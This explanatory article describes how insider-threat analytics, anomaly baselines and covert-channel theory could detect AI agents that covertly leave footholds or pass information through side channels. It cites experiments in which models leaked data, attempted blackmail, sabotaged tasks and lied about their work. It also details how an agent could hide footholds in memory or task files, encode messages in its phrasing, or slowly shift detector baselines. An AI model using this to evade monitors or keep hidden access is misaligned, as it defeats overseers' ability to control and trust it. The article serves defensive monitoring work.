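# Detecting covert persistence by AI agents using insider threat analytics

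## What insider threat analytics is, and why AI agents are compared to insiders

Insider threat analytics is the analysis of activity records to find harmful use of legitimate access. A bank might use it to detect a clerk copying customer files in the week before leaving for a competitor, and a government agency might use it to detect an administrator reading documents unrelated to assigned work. Organisations now also give such access to AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools that let them execute commands, change files and call services. An agent could use that access to leave itself a way back into a system after its task should have ended, or to open an unapproved route for passing information. Whether methods developed for employees would detect this depends first on which of the agent's activities are recorded.

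Most computer defences guard a boundary. A firewall blocks connections from unknown places, and a login page keeps out people without a password. Neither stops an employee who misuses a permission, because the employee is already inside, or a thief who has the employee's password. *Computer Security Threat Monitoring and Surveillance* (James P. Anderson Co., 1980), an early and widely used report, observed that a computer treats anyone with the right identifier and password as a legitimate user. An outside attack therefore becomes an internal one once the attacker gets past the access controls.

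The analyst is left with telemetry, the records that systems produce of activity such as logins, commands, file changes and network connections. A typical record gives an account, a time, a machine and an action. Anderson had only the records that mainframes kept for billing, and on some systems these gave the number of pages a job had moved without showing whether the job read or wrote them. Today's records are far more detailed, but they still show only what an account did, and the analyst has to guess why. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes the usual workaround in a review of AI in cybersecurity: model how each user normally works and flag departures. This is laborious because people's habits drift, so analysts must keep adjusting the models, and a model trained on one company's staff rarely suits another's.

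### Anderson's three kinds of internal misuser

Anderson divided insiders who might misuse a system into three classes and ranked them by how hard they are to find in the records.

A masquerader uses someone else's account. Because the owner keeps using it too, the masquerader's activity adds to the usual amount, and Anderson expected it to show up as logins at odd hours, unusual frequency of use, unusual volumes of data or references to unfamiliar files. As an example, he compared five users' hourly login counts on two days about three weeks apart. For each user, he squared the difference for each hour and added up the squares, which gave scores of 0, 8, 11, 41 and 107. The test would flag anyone above a chosen cut-off to a security officer. The two users with the highest scores may simply have kept irregular hours. Anderson also saw that the test fails for a user who is active at every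 hour of every day, as an AI agent easily can be.

A misfeasor misuses access they legitimately have. (Anderson wrote "legitimate user" and "misfeasance"; the noun "misfeasor" appears in later teaching material such as *Intruders* (2025).) This misuse may involve no extra activity to detect. Anderson thought no statistical method would catch someone who extracted two more records than their job required, but that wholesale copying, or reading files unrelated to their work, should be detectable.

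The clandestine user takes supervisory control of the machine and can then work below the level at which it keeps records, or turn recording off. Such a user becomes visible only when acting like a masquerader or a misfeasor. Anderson suggested continuously comparing the operating system with a reference copy. He also wanted each major component to keep its own records, so that an intruder would have to subvert all of them.

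Which of these an agent resembles depends on its account and permissions, and hardly at all on the underlying model. An agent with its own account and a fixed set of permissions is a potential misfeasor, whose small misuses are hard to tell from normal work. An agent that runs under a developer's login, or uses a key it found in a file, is closer to a masquerader. But Anderson's main clue is weaker in that case, because the developer wanted the agent to do extra work in the developer's name. An agent with administrator rights over the machine that stores its logs could hide its activity as a clandestine user does. A single agent can move between these categories within a session.

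### Malicious, careless and compromised

Anderson classified misuse by its route, and present-day programmes also classify it by cause. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as "any person" who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. It distinguishes malicious insiders, who act for gain or out of a grievance, from negligent ones, who ignore known rules, and accidental ones, who make mistakes such as sending a sensitive document to a mistyped address. It also lists contractors and other third parties, and insiders who collude with an outsider.

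Practitioners often reduce the list to malicious, negligent and compromised insiders. A compromised insider is someone whose account has been taken over by an outsider. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) quotes Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust using these categories. It also quotes Rex Booth of SailPoint on the problem that, when the credentials are genuine, investigators can seldom tell from the records which of the three they are looking at.

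Two of the three categories apply to agents with little change. A careless agent deletes the wrong directory or publishes a private file while trying to do its job. A compromised agent follows an outsider's instructions. *Beware of double agents*, a November 2025 article by Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, calls this the "confused deputy" problem. An agent receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide commands in a document that the agent has good reason to read. Unlike someone who hijacks an employee's login, the attacker doesn't steal the agent's account.

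The idea of malice transfers poorly from human insiders to AI agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) coins the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against its operators' wishes because training gave it a slightly wrong goal, with no outside adversary. The survey compares such an agent to a loyal employee who has absorbed a distorted version of the organisation's aims. This employee has no grudge, expects no payment, and would look like an asset until circumstances changed.

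Most official definitions of an insider do not yet cover AI agents. CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine the new material on AI deals only with AI used to manipulate or deceive. Under a wider definition that drops the word "person", an insider is anyone or anything that acts with access the organisation has granted, which can include an AI agent.

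### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

An alarm is a guess from records, and three numbers describe how good a detector's guesses are. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 agent sessions, 20 of them harmful, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless sessions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

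The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm: 16 of 20, or 80 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise one: 49 of 980, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 16 of 65, or about 25 percent. So a false positive rate that sounds low can go with alarms that are wrong three times out of four, because harmless sessions are so much more common. (A detector that never raised an alarm would classify 98 percent of these sessions correctly and be useless.)

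A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without its unit. Five percent per session means two false alarms a day for an agent that runs 40 sessions a day. The rate also depends on design choices. Anderson's prototype reported any session in which a measured quantity was more than 2.58 standard deviations from its average, which he equated with the outer five percent of cases. For a normally distributed quantity, the correct figure is about one percent, but the prototype measured several quantities per session, and each could trigger a false alarm.

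### The argument for treating agents as insiders

In an October 2026 essay, *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, compares AI models to insiders (Nadella, 2026). He argues that companies are giving models their most sensitive data and letting them take actions on which the business depends, and that any sufficiently capable actor in that position can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control. He says the models need not be malicious, and he sets aside the problem of alignment, which is getting a model to pursue the aims its makers intended.

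Another premise is that examining a model does not reliably explain its behaviour. Nobody can yet trace that behaviour to particular training data or weights the way engineers can trace ordinary software's behaviour to particular code. Nadella wants models to reason in readable text, but concedes that nobody knows how to make that text consistently reflect the model's actual reasoning. He thinks having one model check another helps, but can also end in "nested black boxes". A company that deploys a model also cannot rely solely on the supplier's assurances, because it remains responsible for what the model does.

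He concludes from these premises that the controls on what a model can reach and do must sit outside the model. He connects this with a security principle from the 1970s, that a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. In practice, this means separating the model from the harness, the software that runs the model in its loop and passes on its commands. It also requires a tamper-proof record of every significant action and a way for an authorised person to stop the model mid-task. He argues that companies already do most of this with powerful employees by establishing identity, limiting privileges, logging activity and setting boundaries.

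The essay's premises are modest and its argument is hard to dispute, but its conclusion is only about permissions and containment. It gives no evidence for the separate claim that an analyst could identify a misbehaving agent from its telemetry. Good logging guarantees a record of what the agent did, but someone still has to tell the harmful entries from the ordinary ones.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) take the comparison further in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network. They use a definition from US government policy, under which an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". To show that AI systems have such access, they cite the US military's platform GenAI.mil, which has reached over 1.3 million users. To show that the systems can do harm, they cite experiments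 in which models leaked information, attempted blackmail, sabotaged tasks or lied about what they had done, though they caution that models may not behave the same way in deployment as in an adversarial test. They call the resulting risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. That is a fair description of the damage, since a leaked file does the same harm whoever sent it. But detection relies on the traces an actor leaves, and agents and employees leave quite different traces.

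### Where agents are easier to watch than staff

An employer sees only part of an employee's work. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists privacy rules, separate bureaucracies and colleagues' reluctance to inform among the things that keep information from managers. With an AI agent, the harness can keep a full transcript of every instruction, command and result, and often the model's written reasoning too. An organisation can read all of it, even in real time, and can hold up an action until someone approves it, a level of monitoring that few employees would accept.

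Investigators can also replay an agent's actions by giving the same model the same inputs, then change one detail to see whether its behaviour changes. They cannot do this with a human suspect. Because a model may respond differently to the same inputs, a single replay is weak evidence, but running a hundred lets investigators estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

These advantages exist only if the organisation knows about the agent and controls its harness. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) covers agents that staff have installed without approval, so its detector has to work from outside the harness. The detector looks for programs that both connect to a model service and launch command shells or automated browsers, because neither behaviour is sufficient evidence by itself. Chat programs, for example, also connect to model services. The detector also uses evidence from configuration files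 and installation traces.

### Where the comparison breaks down

AI agents act quickly. Elastic, a security software company, reports that an AI agent took about 17,600 actions during an intrusion at Hugging Face, a host for AI models and datasets, between 9 and 13 July 2026. *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 600 security chiefs in which detection and response took 15 hours on average. At the pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent would take roughly 2,000 actions in that time.

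AI agents also run in many copies. Analysts often judge an employee against colleagues who do similar work, but comparing copies of one model this way can miss a fault they all share, because the fault is normal for the group. The copies can also all change overnight when the supplier replaces the model behind them, whereas an employee's habits drift over months. A record of an agent's normal activity may therefore describe a model no longer in use. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues that programmed objectives make agents more predictable than people in some respects but allow more sophisticated evasion in others. It identifies the hard part as telling legitimate adaptation from compromise.

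Shared credentials are a more ordinary problem. If three agents and a developer all use one key, the records attribute all their activity to a single actor. This problem has an administrative remedy. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that Microsoft recommends giving every agent an identity, much like an employee's badge, and a named owner, and that Nadella made the same case to a banking audience in Sydney in November.

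The biggest loss in applying insider threat analytics to AI agents is evidence about a person's life, which human programmes rely on heavily. Shaw and Sellers describe a path on which a vulnerable person comes under stress at work, at home or over money, begins to behave in worrying ways, and then gets a clumsy response from managers. They cite research in which 92 percent of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they passed information to a foreign government, and other research in which dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage of critical infrastructure information systems. In 31 percent of insider attacks on financial firms' systems, somebody else had specific knowledge of the plan. These figures help investigators decide where to look first, but they cover offenders, so they reveal little about how many people with the same troubles do no harm.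 Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority go on to act.

AI agents lack the personal warning signs that human insiders may show, such as debts, a resignation or remarks to friends. The nearest substitute for a personal history is the model version's test record, so Pistillo and colleagues recommend adversarial testing in the setting where the model will work, followed by continuous monitoring. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* states that no test before deployment can detect an agentic insider threat, but this is true by definition, because the paper defines the threat partly by its ability to pass such tests. Experiments are needed to show how often real models behave well under test and differently afterwards.

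Many of the people who promote the comparison sell products that it would justify buying. DTEX (2026), an insider risk vendor, writes that agents "must be treated as privileged insiders" and calls for continuous behavioural monitoring. SailPoint and BeyondTrust sell products for managing identities and access. Microsoft sells agent identities and security software, and Bell's article promotes both. These commercial interests don't count against Nadella's premises, which readers can check without trusting him, but they are a reason to be cautious about the numbers. Pogorelec reports a survey by Trellix, a security vendor, that found AI agent insider risk at 95 percent of companies. The survey records what security chiefs told Trellix and doesn't count incidents.

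## What counts as covert persistence and as a side channel

Security teams commonly describe intruders who stay in a system using the vocabulary of ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK groups techniques by the attacker's aim and calls each aim a tactic. Its persistence tactic covers the methods attackers use to keep their access despite restarts, password changes and other interruptions that could end it. Examples include creating a second account and adding a program that starts with the machine.

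ATT&CK's definition of persistence is written for adversaries, who have no legitimate reason to be on the machine, so any method they use to stay there is illegitimate. An agent's owner, however, may have asked it to install software, create accounts and schedule jobs, and much of what it leaves behind is what the owner wanted. A definition for agents therefore needs conditions that ATT&CK's definition doesn't need.

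Covert persistence is a change that lets an agent keep or regain access or influence, outlasts the task, and was neither approved by someone entitled to approve it nor disclosed by the agent. A foothold is the specific thing that provides this access or influence, such as an account, a key, a scheduled job or a plugin. The definition includes influence because an agent can affect what happens without ever logging in again, for example by leaving an instruction in a file that later agents read and follow.

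### What each condition excludes

Suppose an agent gives itself access to a folder, copies a file, removes the access ten minutes later and mentions none of it. That may be serious misuse, but it is not persistence, because the agent did not keep the access. Without the condition that the change outlasts the task, the definition would cover every unapproved action an agent failed to mention.

*Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as ordinary operating-system processes, sorts an agent's state by how long it lasts. Working memory disappears when the process ends, environment variables (settings that a program hands to the programs it starts) pass to child processes, and files stay until someone deletes them. The test for persistence should be whether the state remains usable after the agent's authority to do the work has run out, not whether it is stored in a file. A child process can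 keep running after the task is over, and an agent that works across several sessions needs its files to survive between them. For an agent with no natural finishing point, nobody can apply this test unless the organisation sets a review date.

Without the approval condition, the definition would cover a large share of the agents now in use. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, found five that keep no memory between tasks, but Cline and Gemini CLI let the model write instruction files for its later sessions, and OpenCode stores every message and tool output. Someone who knowingly turns on such a feature has approved it, even if the agent doesn't report each entry.

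That approval has limits, though. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) separates several things that people call persistence, including the ability to resume a task, memory of past events and retention of credentials, and recommends reporting them "object by object". Permission to keep notes does not include permission to keep a password. Approval can also expire. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that carry state between tasks, gives the example of a stored credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse.

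Under the disclosure condition, an agent that creates an unapproved account and reports it in its closing summary has not engaged in covert persistence. It has broken a rule, but its owner can promptly delete the account. A record of the command in the harness's transcript is not disclosure by itself, because it may be one line among thousands that nobody reads. A workable standard is that the agent tells the person responsible for the affected system, in a place where that person looks, and accurately enough for them to find and undo the change. Describing an administrator account as "test data" would fail that standard.

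### Where footholds sit

ATT&CK lists persistence techniques by method. For an analyst, it is more useful to sort footholds by where the lasting state is stored, because the location determines which system records the change. The examples below come mostly from ATT&CK. Their traces correspond roughly to telemetry types such as account modification, scheduled job creation, service creation and file modification, which appear in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for the October release of ATT&CK.

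| Where the state sits | Examples | Trace of its creation | Trace of its later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts and keys | New account, added login key, extra role, delegated mailbox access | Account or permission change in the identity system; change to a key file | Logins after the task has ended |
| Scheduled jobs and services | Timed job, program that starts with the machine | Job or service creation record | Programs that start when no user is present |
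| Plugins and build files | Browser or editor extension, startup script, altered software image | File change; new version in the code history or image store | A familiar program loads an unfamiliar component |
| Agent memory and instructions | Memory file, instruction file, altered tool description | File change, often through the agent's own writing tool; entry in the harness transcript | Often only a change in how later sessions behave |
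| External services | Connected cloud application, account with an outside provider | Consent or settings record at the provider; outgoing connection | The provider's access log, and perhaps nothing on the organisation's own machines |

Accounts and scheduled jobs leave the clearest traces, because operating systems and identity systems have dedicated records for them. An exception is the use of existing valid accounts, which MITRE also counts as a persistence technique but which may involve no change. If an agent's credentials still work a month after its project closed, the organisation has failed to revoke them, but the agent has not created a foothold unless it has copied them somewhere for later use.

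Build files are harder to follow because the foothold and the access it gives can be on different machines. An altered software image sits in a store until a deployment tool copies it to a server. If the tool always takes the latest image, wiping the server does not help because the next copy restores the alteration.

An agent's own memory is the category with the least precedent in employee monitoring. *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026) describes an agent that can write to two files, a memory file and a task file. The software inserts the memory file into the model's instructions at the start of every session. A timer wakes the agent, every 30 minutes by default, to carry out the tasks in the task file. An agent that adds a line to the task file has in effect scheduled a job, but the operating system records only an edit to a text file, because the timer already existed.

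A changed configuration file also outlives the single agent and affects every agent that shares it, according to *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in MITRE's companion catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Another MITRE entry, *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, covers tools whose hidden logic or altered descriptions can steer an agent for as long as it uses them. Both entries assume that an outside attacker tampers with the agent, but an agent could use the same files to tamper with its successors.

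Some kinds of text in memory affect a model more reliably than others. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) reports a small test (n = 10) on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, in which planted preferences and instructions still affected the model ten turns later in every case. A planted persona persisted in 10 percent of cases, and the model corrected planted factual errors every time. The paper also analyses a method of persistence that needs no readable note, in which a plugin registers code to run whenever a certain event occurs, and the software saves that registration and reloads it at the next start. The paper argues that standard logging would largely miss this, but it bases the claim on an analysis of the mechanism, not an observed attack.

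### Lampson's confinement problem

A foothold preserves access, while a side channel moves information. The study of side channels goes back to *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973), which describes a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Wrong answers would show the customer that the program does its job badly, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

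Lampson listed ways such a program could leak data. It could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, or encode it in the bill, which the owner has to see. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time could detect the changes in speed. He sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which he defined as those "not intended for information transfer at all".

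His first condition for confinement is that a program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot keep information from one call to the next. Otherwise, it could collect a customer's data and hand it over when its owner calls. Persistence can therefore enable leakage, and an agent's memory file is also a channel to its later sessions.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would confine it completely, but Lampson considered this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer determine everything the program sends through its legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer can work out the bill from published prices, and the operating system can slow the program down so that its load on the machine matches what the customer specified. This requires a list of all the channels, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find every one in a system of even moderate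 complexity. An easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, but a low rate still lets small secrets out. Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that the most valuable secret may be a 512-bit encryption key, which would leak in less than nine minutes at one bit per second.

*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends Lampson's setting from programs that someone has specified to agents that have learned to act strategically. This matters when listing channels because a capable agent might work out a route during the task. Lampson's program could use only the routes its author had built into it, which an investigator could in principle find in the code.

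### Storage channels and timing channels

Later work divided covert channels into storage and timing channels. The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, which the US National Computer Security Center published in 1993, gives the standard definitions. In a storage channel, one process directly or indirectly writes to a storage location and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource so that another detects a change in response times.

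The writing can be very indirect. On Unix, an attempt to remove a directory fails if the directory still has files in it. A process with access to secret data can put a file in a directory or take it out, and a process without that access can then try to remove the directory and check for an error. Each attempt passes one bit without creating anything that resembles a message.

The sender and receiver in a timing channel need some common notion of time, as *Time Protection* (2018) notes. The guideline itself states that there is no fundamental theoretical distinction between storage and timing channels, and Wray (1992) discusses channels that fit neither class clearly. The division is still useful to an analyst because the two kinds of channel leave different evidence. A storage channel makes a change that a log may record, such as creating a file, while a timing channel may leave only a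 series of permitted events whose spacing carries the information.

Language models create some additional channels. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system that restricts agents, lists the channels that would remain under its restrictions: the intervals between an agent's calls, whether the agent makes a call at all, the length of its outputs, and its choice among equally acceptable summaries or phrasings. Unlike an accounting program, which normally has one correct total to print, a language model asked for a summary can choose among thousands of acceptable ones, and its choice can carry a message.

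### Three things people call a side channel

Suppose an agent is allowed to query an outside search service, and it puts a patient's name in the query. This is an unapproved use of an approved channel. Millen uses the term "information hiding" for the hidden version, in which the parties may talk only about certain subjects and the sender hides forbidden content among the permitted content. Agents can also leak information without hiding it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) examines seven ordinary parts of an agent system through which private information can leave an agent, including its final answer, messages to other agents, tool inputs, shared memory and execution logs. According to the paper, agents often paraphrase protected information in free text, so a search for the exact words may miss it.

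In the strict sense, a covert channel connects parties that the rules keep apart, or uses a mechanism that nobody meant for communication. The *covert channel* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, requires two cooperating entities that break the security policy without exceeding their access authorisations. The Unix directory is an example, since each process does only what the system allows.

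Cryptographers use "side channel" to mean unintended leakage. NIST's *side channel* entry describes an attacker who infers a secret from a program's running time, memory use, power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023) distinguishes covert-channel attacks from side-channel attacks by the sender, who is malicious in the first and a victim in the second, even when both exploit the same hardware.

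Sources draw these distinctions differently. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) counts any secret use of a channel against its specified purpose as covert, including hanging up a phone call as soon as it is answered to send a prearranged signal. Monitoring agents requires an even broader term, so a side channel in the broad sense is any unapproved route by which an agent passes information to another agent, a later session or the outside. This includes misused approved channels, covert channels and unintended leakage, because all three let information reach someone who should not have it. Approval must cover the use as well as the connection, so approval to query a search service does not extend to sending it patient names.

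### Four hard cases

*An agent saves notes so that it can resume its work.* This is normally neither covert persistence nor a side channel, because the notes outlast the session but not the task, and the owner has approved the memory feature. The contents of the notes can change that classification. Ding and colleagues suggest asking of any stored item what authority it has, whom and what it applies to, where it came from, whether anyone can revise it or undo its effects, and whether it serves as evidence or as a command. "The test suite takes nine minutes" is evidence about one project. "Skip the approval step for deployments" is a command that could apply to every later project, and an agent that wrote it without being asked and without telling anyone would have created a foothold.

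*An agent leaves a scheduled job that the task plausibly required.* An owner who asks for a sales report that "stays up to date" has arguably approved a job that refreshes it, but one who asks for this month's figures has not. For requests between these two, the analyst can check whether the job does only what the report needs, has no more access than that requires and has an end date. Even a clearly approved job can keep running after the approval no longer applies, since policies change and the job may affect different people a year later. If the request was vague and the agent did not mention the job, the right classification is "unresolved" until the owner answers.

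An agent might create an account without approval to get round a broken login. The account outlasts the task unless the agent deletes it. An agent that reports the account in its closing summary has broken a rule openly, but leaving it out makes the account covert persistence, even if the agent's only aim was to finish the job.

*An agent writes a message to other agents in a shared store that it is allowed to use.* Access controls cannot settle whether this is a side channel, because the agent has permission to write and the others have permission to read. The *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline* says that a system in which users decide who may access their files cannot determine whether a program acting for a user is releasing that user's information legitimately. That requires a rule about what information each agent may share, and with whom. The message is ordinary work if the organisation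 set up the store so that its agents could coordinate, but it is a side channel if the organisation meant to keep two of them apart, perhaps because each sees half of a sensitive record. Many organisations may have no such rule, and they cannot classify the message until they write one.

### Does intent belong in the definition?

ATT&CK describes persistence both by its purpose, as techniques that adversaries "use to keep access", and by its effect, as changes that "let them maintain" a foothold. The difference rarely matters for human intruders, who seldom install a hidden login by accident, but an agent can easily leave one as a by-product of its work.

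A log of the broken login might contain three failed logins at 14:02 and the creation of an administrator account at 14:04. The agent finishes at 14:31 with a summary that omits the account. Nine days later, someone logs in using that account.

Under a definition by effect, the analyst has almost everything needed by 14:31. The log and the current list of accounts show that the agent created the account and that the account still exists, and the summary shows that the agent did not disclose it. The analyst still needs a record of approvals to check whether anyone approved it.

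A definition by purpose is much harder to apply. An agent trying to finish its task could have produced the same entries up to 14:31 as one trying to secure a way back. The administrator rights look suspicious if ordinary rights would have been enough, but a careless agent also takes more than it needs. The later login could come from the same agent, another agent that found the password, or an outsider. Signs of concealment, such as deleted log entries or a misleading account name, would be stronger evidence. Investigators could also replay the task with a working login. If the agent still creates the account in many replays, the broken login does not explain it. The model's written reasoning may also help, though it does not reliably reflect how the model decided. All this evidence can make a purpose more or less likely, but it cannot settle what the purpose was.

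Intent could arguably be included anyway. "Covert" ordinarily implies hiding, and NIST's "cooperating entities" suggests a sender who means to communicate. A definition by effect also covers both forgetfulness and scheming, so analysts get more cases with innocent explanations. But an abandoned administrator account is equally useful to a thief whether it was left by accident or on purpose. There is also precedent for leaving intent out. Under one definition in the 1993 guideline, a communication is covert if and only if the security policy forbids it, whatever the sender meant.

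The definition by effect is better for raising alarms and counting cases because analysts are likely to have the evidence needed to apply it. Purpose matters afterwards, when the organisation has to choose between correcting an agent's instructions and withdrawing the model. However, even the definition by effect requires a record of approvals as well as telemetry. Without that record, the organisation can establish from its logs only that the account outlasted the task and that the agent did not mention it.

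## Baselines and anomaly scores

An analyst who sees the log entry for an unapproved account can tell that it needs checking, but it may be one of several hundred thousand entries that day. Fixed rules can flag changes that are nearly always suspicious, such as turning off logging. For other changes, detectors usually learn what an account normally does and raise an alarm when its activity differs.

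Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) gave this approach its standard form. Denning hypothesized that security violations show up as abnormal patterns in a system's audit records. A detector built this way needs no list of known attacks, and the same design works on any system that keeps suitable records. However, the unusual activity the detector finds is often harmless, and it misses harmful activity that looks ordinary.

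### Denning's model, step by step

The analyst first chooses a subject, which is the user, program or group named in the records as the source of activity, and then chooses what to measure about it over a fixed period, such as a day or a login session. Denning proposed measuring the number of events, the time between two events, and the amount of a resource that the subject uses. The detector stores a summary of past values as the subject's profile. In the simplest case, the profile is an average and a standard deviation, which measures how far values typically fall from the average. At the end of each new period, the detector compares the new value with the profile, records an anomaly if the two differ by more than a set limit, and updates the profile.

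For an AI agent, the subject could be the agent's account, the period a session, and the measurement the number of files the agent writes outside its workspace (the folder it is supposed to work in). Suppose that the agent has averaged 2 such writes per session, with a standard deviation of 1, and that a new session has 7. The z-score gives the distance from the average in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ = (7 − 2) / 1 = 5

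Here x is the new value, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation. Anderson's prototype raised an alarm for scores beyond 2.58, so it would have easily flagged this session.

But suppose the agent spent the session on a deployment, a task that installs software on servers, and that agents on deployment tasks average 8 such writes with a standard deviation of 3. Against that baseline, the score is

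z = (7 − 8) / 3 ≈ −0.3

The same seven writes are extreme against this agent's own baseline but slightly below average for a deployment. Neither score accounts for what the agent wrote, so the scores cannot show which baseline is right. The deployment baseline would miss a write that added a login key to let the agent back in, but the agent's own baseline would raise a false alarm if all seven writes were part of the installation.

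A z-score of 5 is also weaker evidence than it would be if the counts followed a bell curve, where a value that high would occur about once in 3.5 million sessions. Counts of file writes seldom follow a bell curve, because a few legitimate sessions involve far more writes than the rest. Denning used Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a weaker guarantee but holds for any distribution. It states that at most 1/d² of values lie d or more standard deviations from the average, which is 4 percent for d = 5. In the worst case, an agent that runs 40 sessions a day could therefore set off an average of 1.6 false alarms a day.

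### Self-baselines, peer groups and windows

A self-baseline compares a subject with its own past, so it detects changes but not anything the subject has always done. A peer-group baseline compares the subject with others that do similar work. It can detect a subject that has been unusual from the start, but it also raises false alarms about anyone whose job is different. Many systems use both. *An AI Security Agent for University ACMIS* (2026) describes a monitor for a university's records system that profiles each user's login hours, session length, actions and location over 30 days. It scores a new session by the share of these features that fall outside the profile. For payments, the monitor uses a peer group and raises an alarm when someone generates payment references faster than the 99th percentile for that class of user.

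The monitor also flags "impossible travel", meaning two logins that would have required the user to travel faster than 900 km/h. This test is nearly useless for an agent, since two copies can legitimately run in different data centres at the same time.

Time of day can matter as much as the choice of peers. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a cloud company with 200 people, 23 services and 26 types of attack. The actors were simulated people and ordinary programs, not AI agents. Every detector with a tolerable number of alarms missed the 39 cases in which an attacker copied data in bulk and left traces in only one log. Canale then added baselines that compared each account's reading of each table with the same hour on other days, and these found 29 of the 39 with no extra false positives. Baselines that ignored the hour raised alarms on the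 nightly backups and missed 12 of the 14 cases in which the attacker copied data between sites. Canale designed the hourly baselines after seeing what the other detectors had missed, so the result shows that a good comparison existed but is weaker evidence about whether an analyst would have chosen it beforehand.

Anomaly scores also depend on the period over which events are counted. Suppose an agent averages 2 writes outside its workspace per session, with a standard deviation of 1, and then starts making 3, where the extra write is always a copy of a key. Each session scores z = 1, which is too low to flag. Over 25 sessions, though, the expected total is 50 with a standard deviation of 5 (if the sessions are independent), so the actual total of 75 scores z = 5. Short periods are better for detecting sudden bursts and long ones for slow accumulation, so a detector for footholds needs both.

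The detector also has to decide how fast to forget, because normal activity drifts. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) uses a common method, a rolling average in which each new value counts for 8 percent:

new μ = 0.08 × latest value + 0.92 × old μ

With this weighting, an observation loses half its influence after about eight more. If the agent in the example moves from 2 writes per session to 7 and stays there, the average climbs to about 4.6 after nine sessions. With the standard deviation held at 1, the z-score falls from 5 to 2.4, below Anderson's cut-off. This is what an operator wants if the agent has taken on new work. If the agent has begun leaving footholds, the detector has nine sessions in which to get somebody's attention before it starts to treat them as normal. (An adversary who knows the method can also shift the baseline on purpose.)

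### Scores for several measurements at once

A z-score handles one number, and a session produces many. The Mahalanobis distance extends the z-score to several measurements by taking into account how they usually vary together:

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Now x and μ are lists of values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of measurements varies together. For two measurements with z-scores z₁ and z₂ and correlation ρ, this becomes D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²). A support agent that normally reads about one customer record for each ticket it closes might have a correlation of 0.9 between the two counts. If both counts are 1.5 standard deviations above average one day, D = 1.5. If records are 1.5 standard deviations above average and tickets are 1.5 below, D = 6.7, although neither count is remarkable alone. The method's weakness is that it assumes normal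 sessions form one cluster. If an agent has two very different kinds of task, its sessions form two clusters with the average in the gap between them, and a session at that average would get the lowest score despite being unlike either kind.

An isolation forest makes no assumption about shape. It builds many random trees, each of which repeatedly picks a measurement and a cut-off value and splits the sessions in two. An odd session tends to end up alone after a few splits, while one in a crowd takes many. *Hybrid Autoencoder-Isolation Forest approach for time series anomaly detection* (2026), a paper on faults in a particle accelerator, gives the standard formula:

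s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

E[h] is the average number of splits needed to isolate the session, n is the number of sessions used for each tree, H(m) is roughly ln m + 0.577, and c(n) is a typical path length for that n. For 256 sessions, c(n) is about 10.2, so a session isolated after 4 splits scores 0.76 and one isolated after 10 scores 0.51. The method is good at finding sessions at the edges of the data but often misses a harmful session whose measurements all lie within the usual ranges.

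An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds an approximation of it. Engineers train it on normal examples, so it should rebuild normal sessions well and unfamiliar ones badly. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the input x and the rebuilt version x̂. The amount of compression affects how well this score separates attacks from normal sessions. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) compressed 18 features through a middle layer of 4, 8 or 16 units. With 4, the network rebuilt even normal examples badly, and with 16 it rebuilt attacks almost as well as normal examples, so they chose 8. An autoencoder can learn complicated combinations of features, but one small change among many normal features adds little to the total error.

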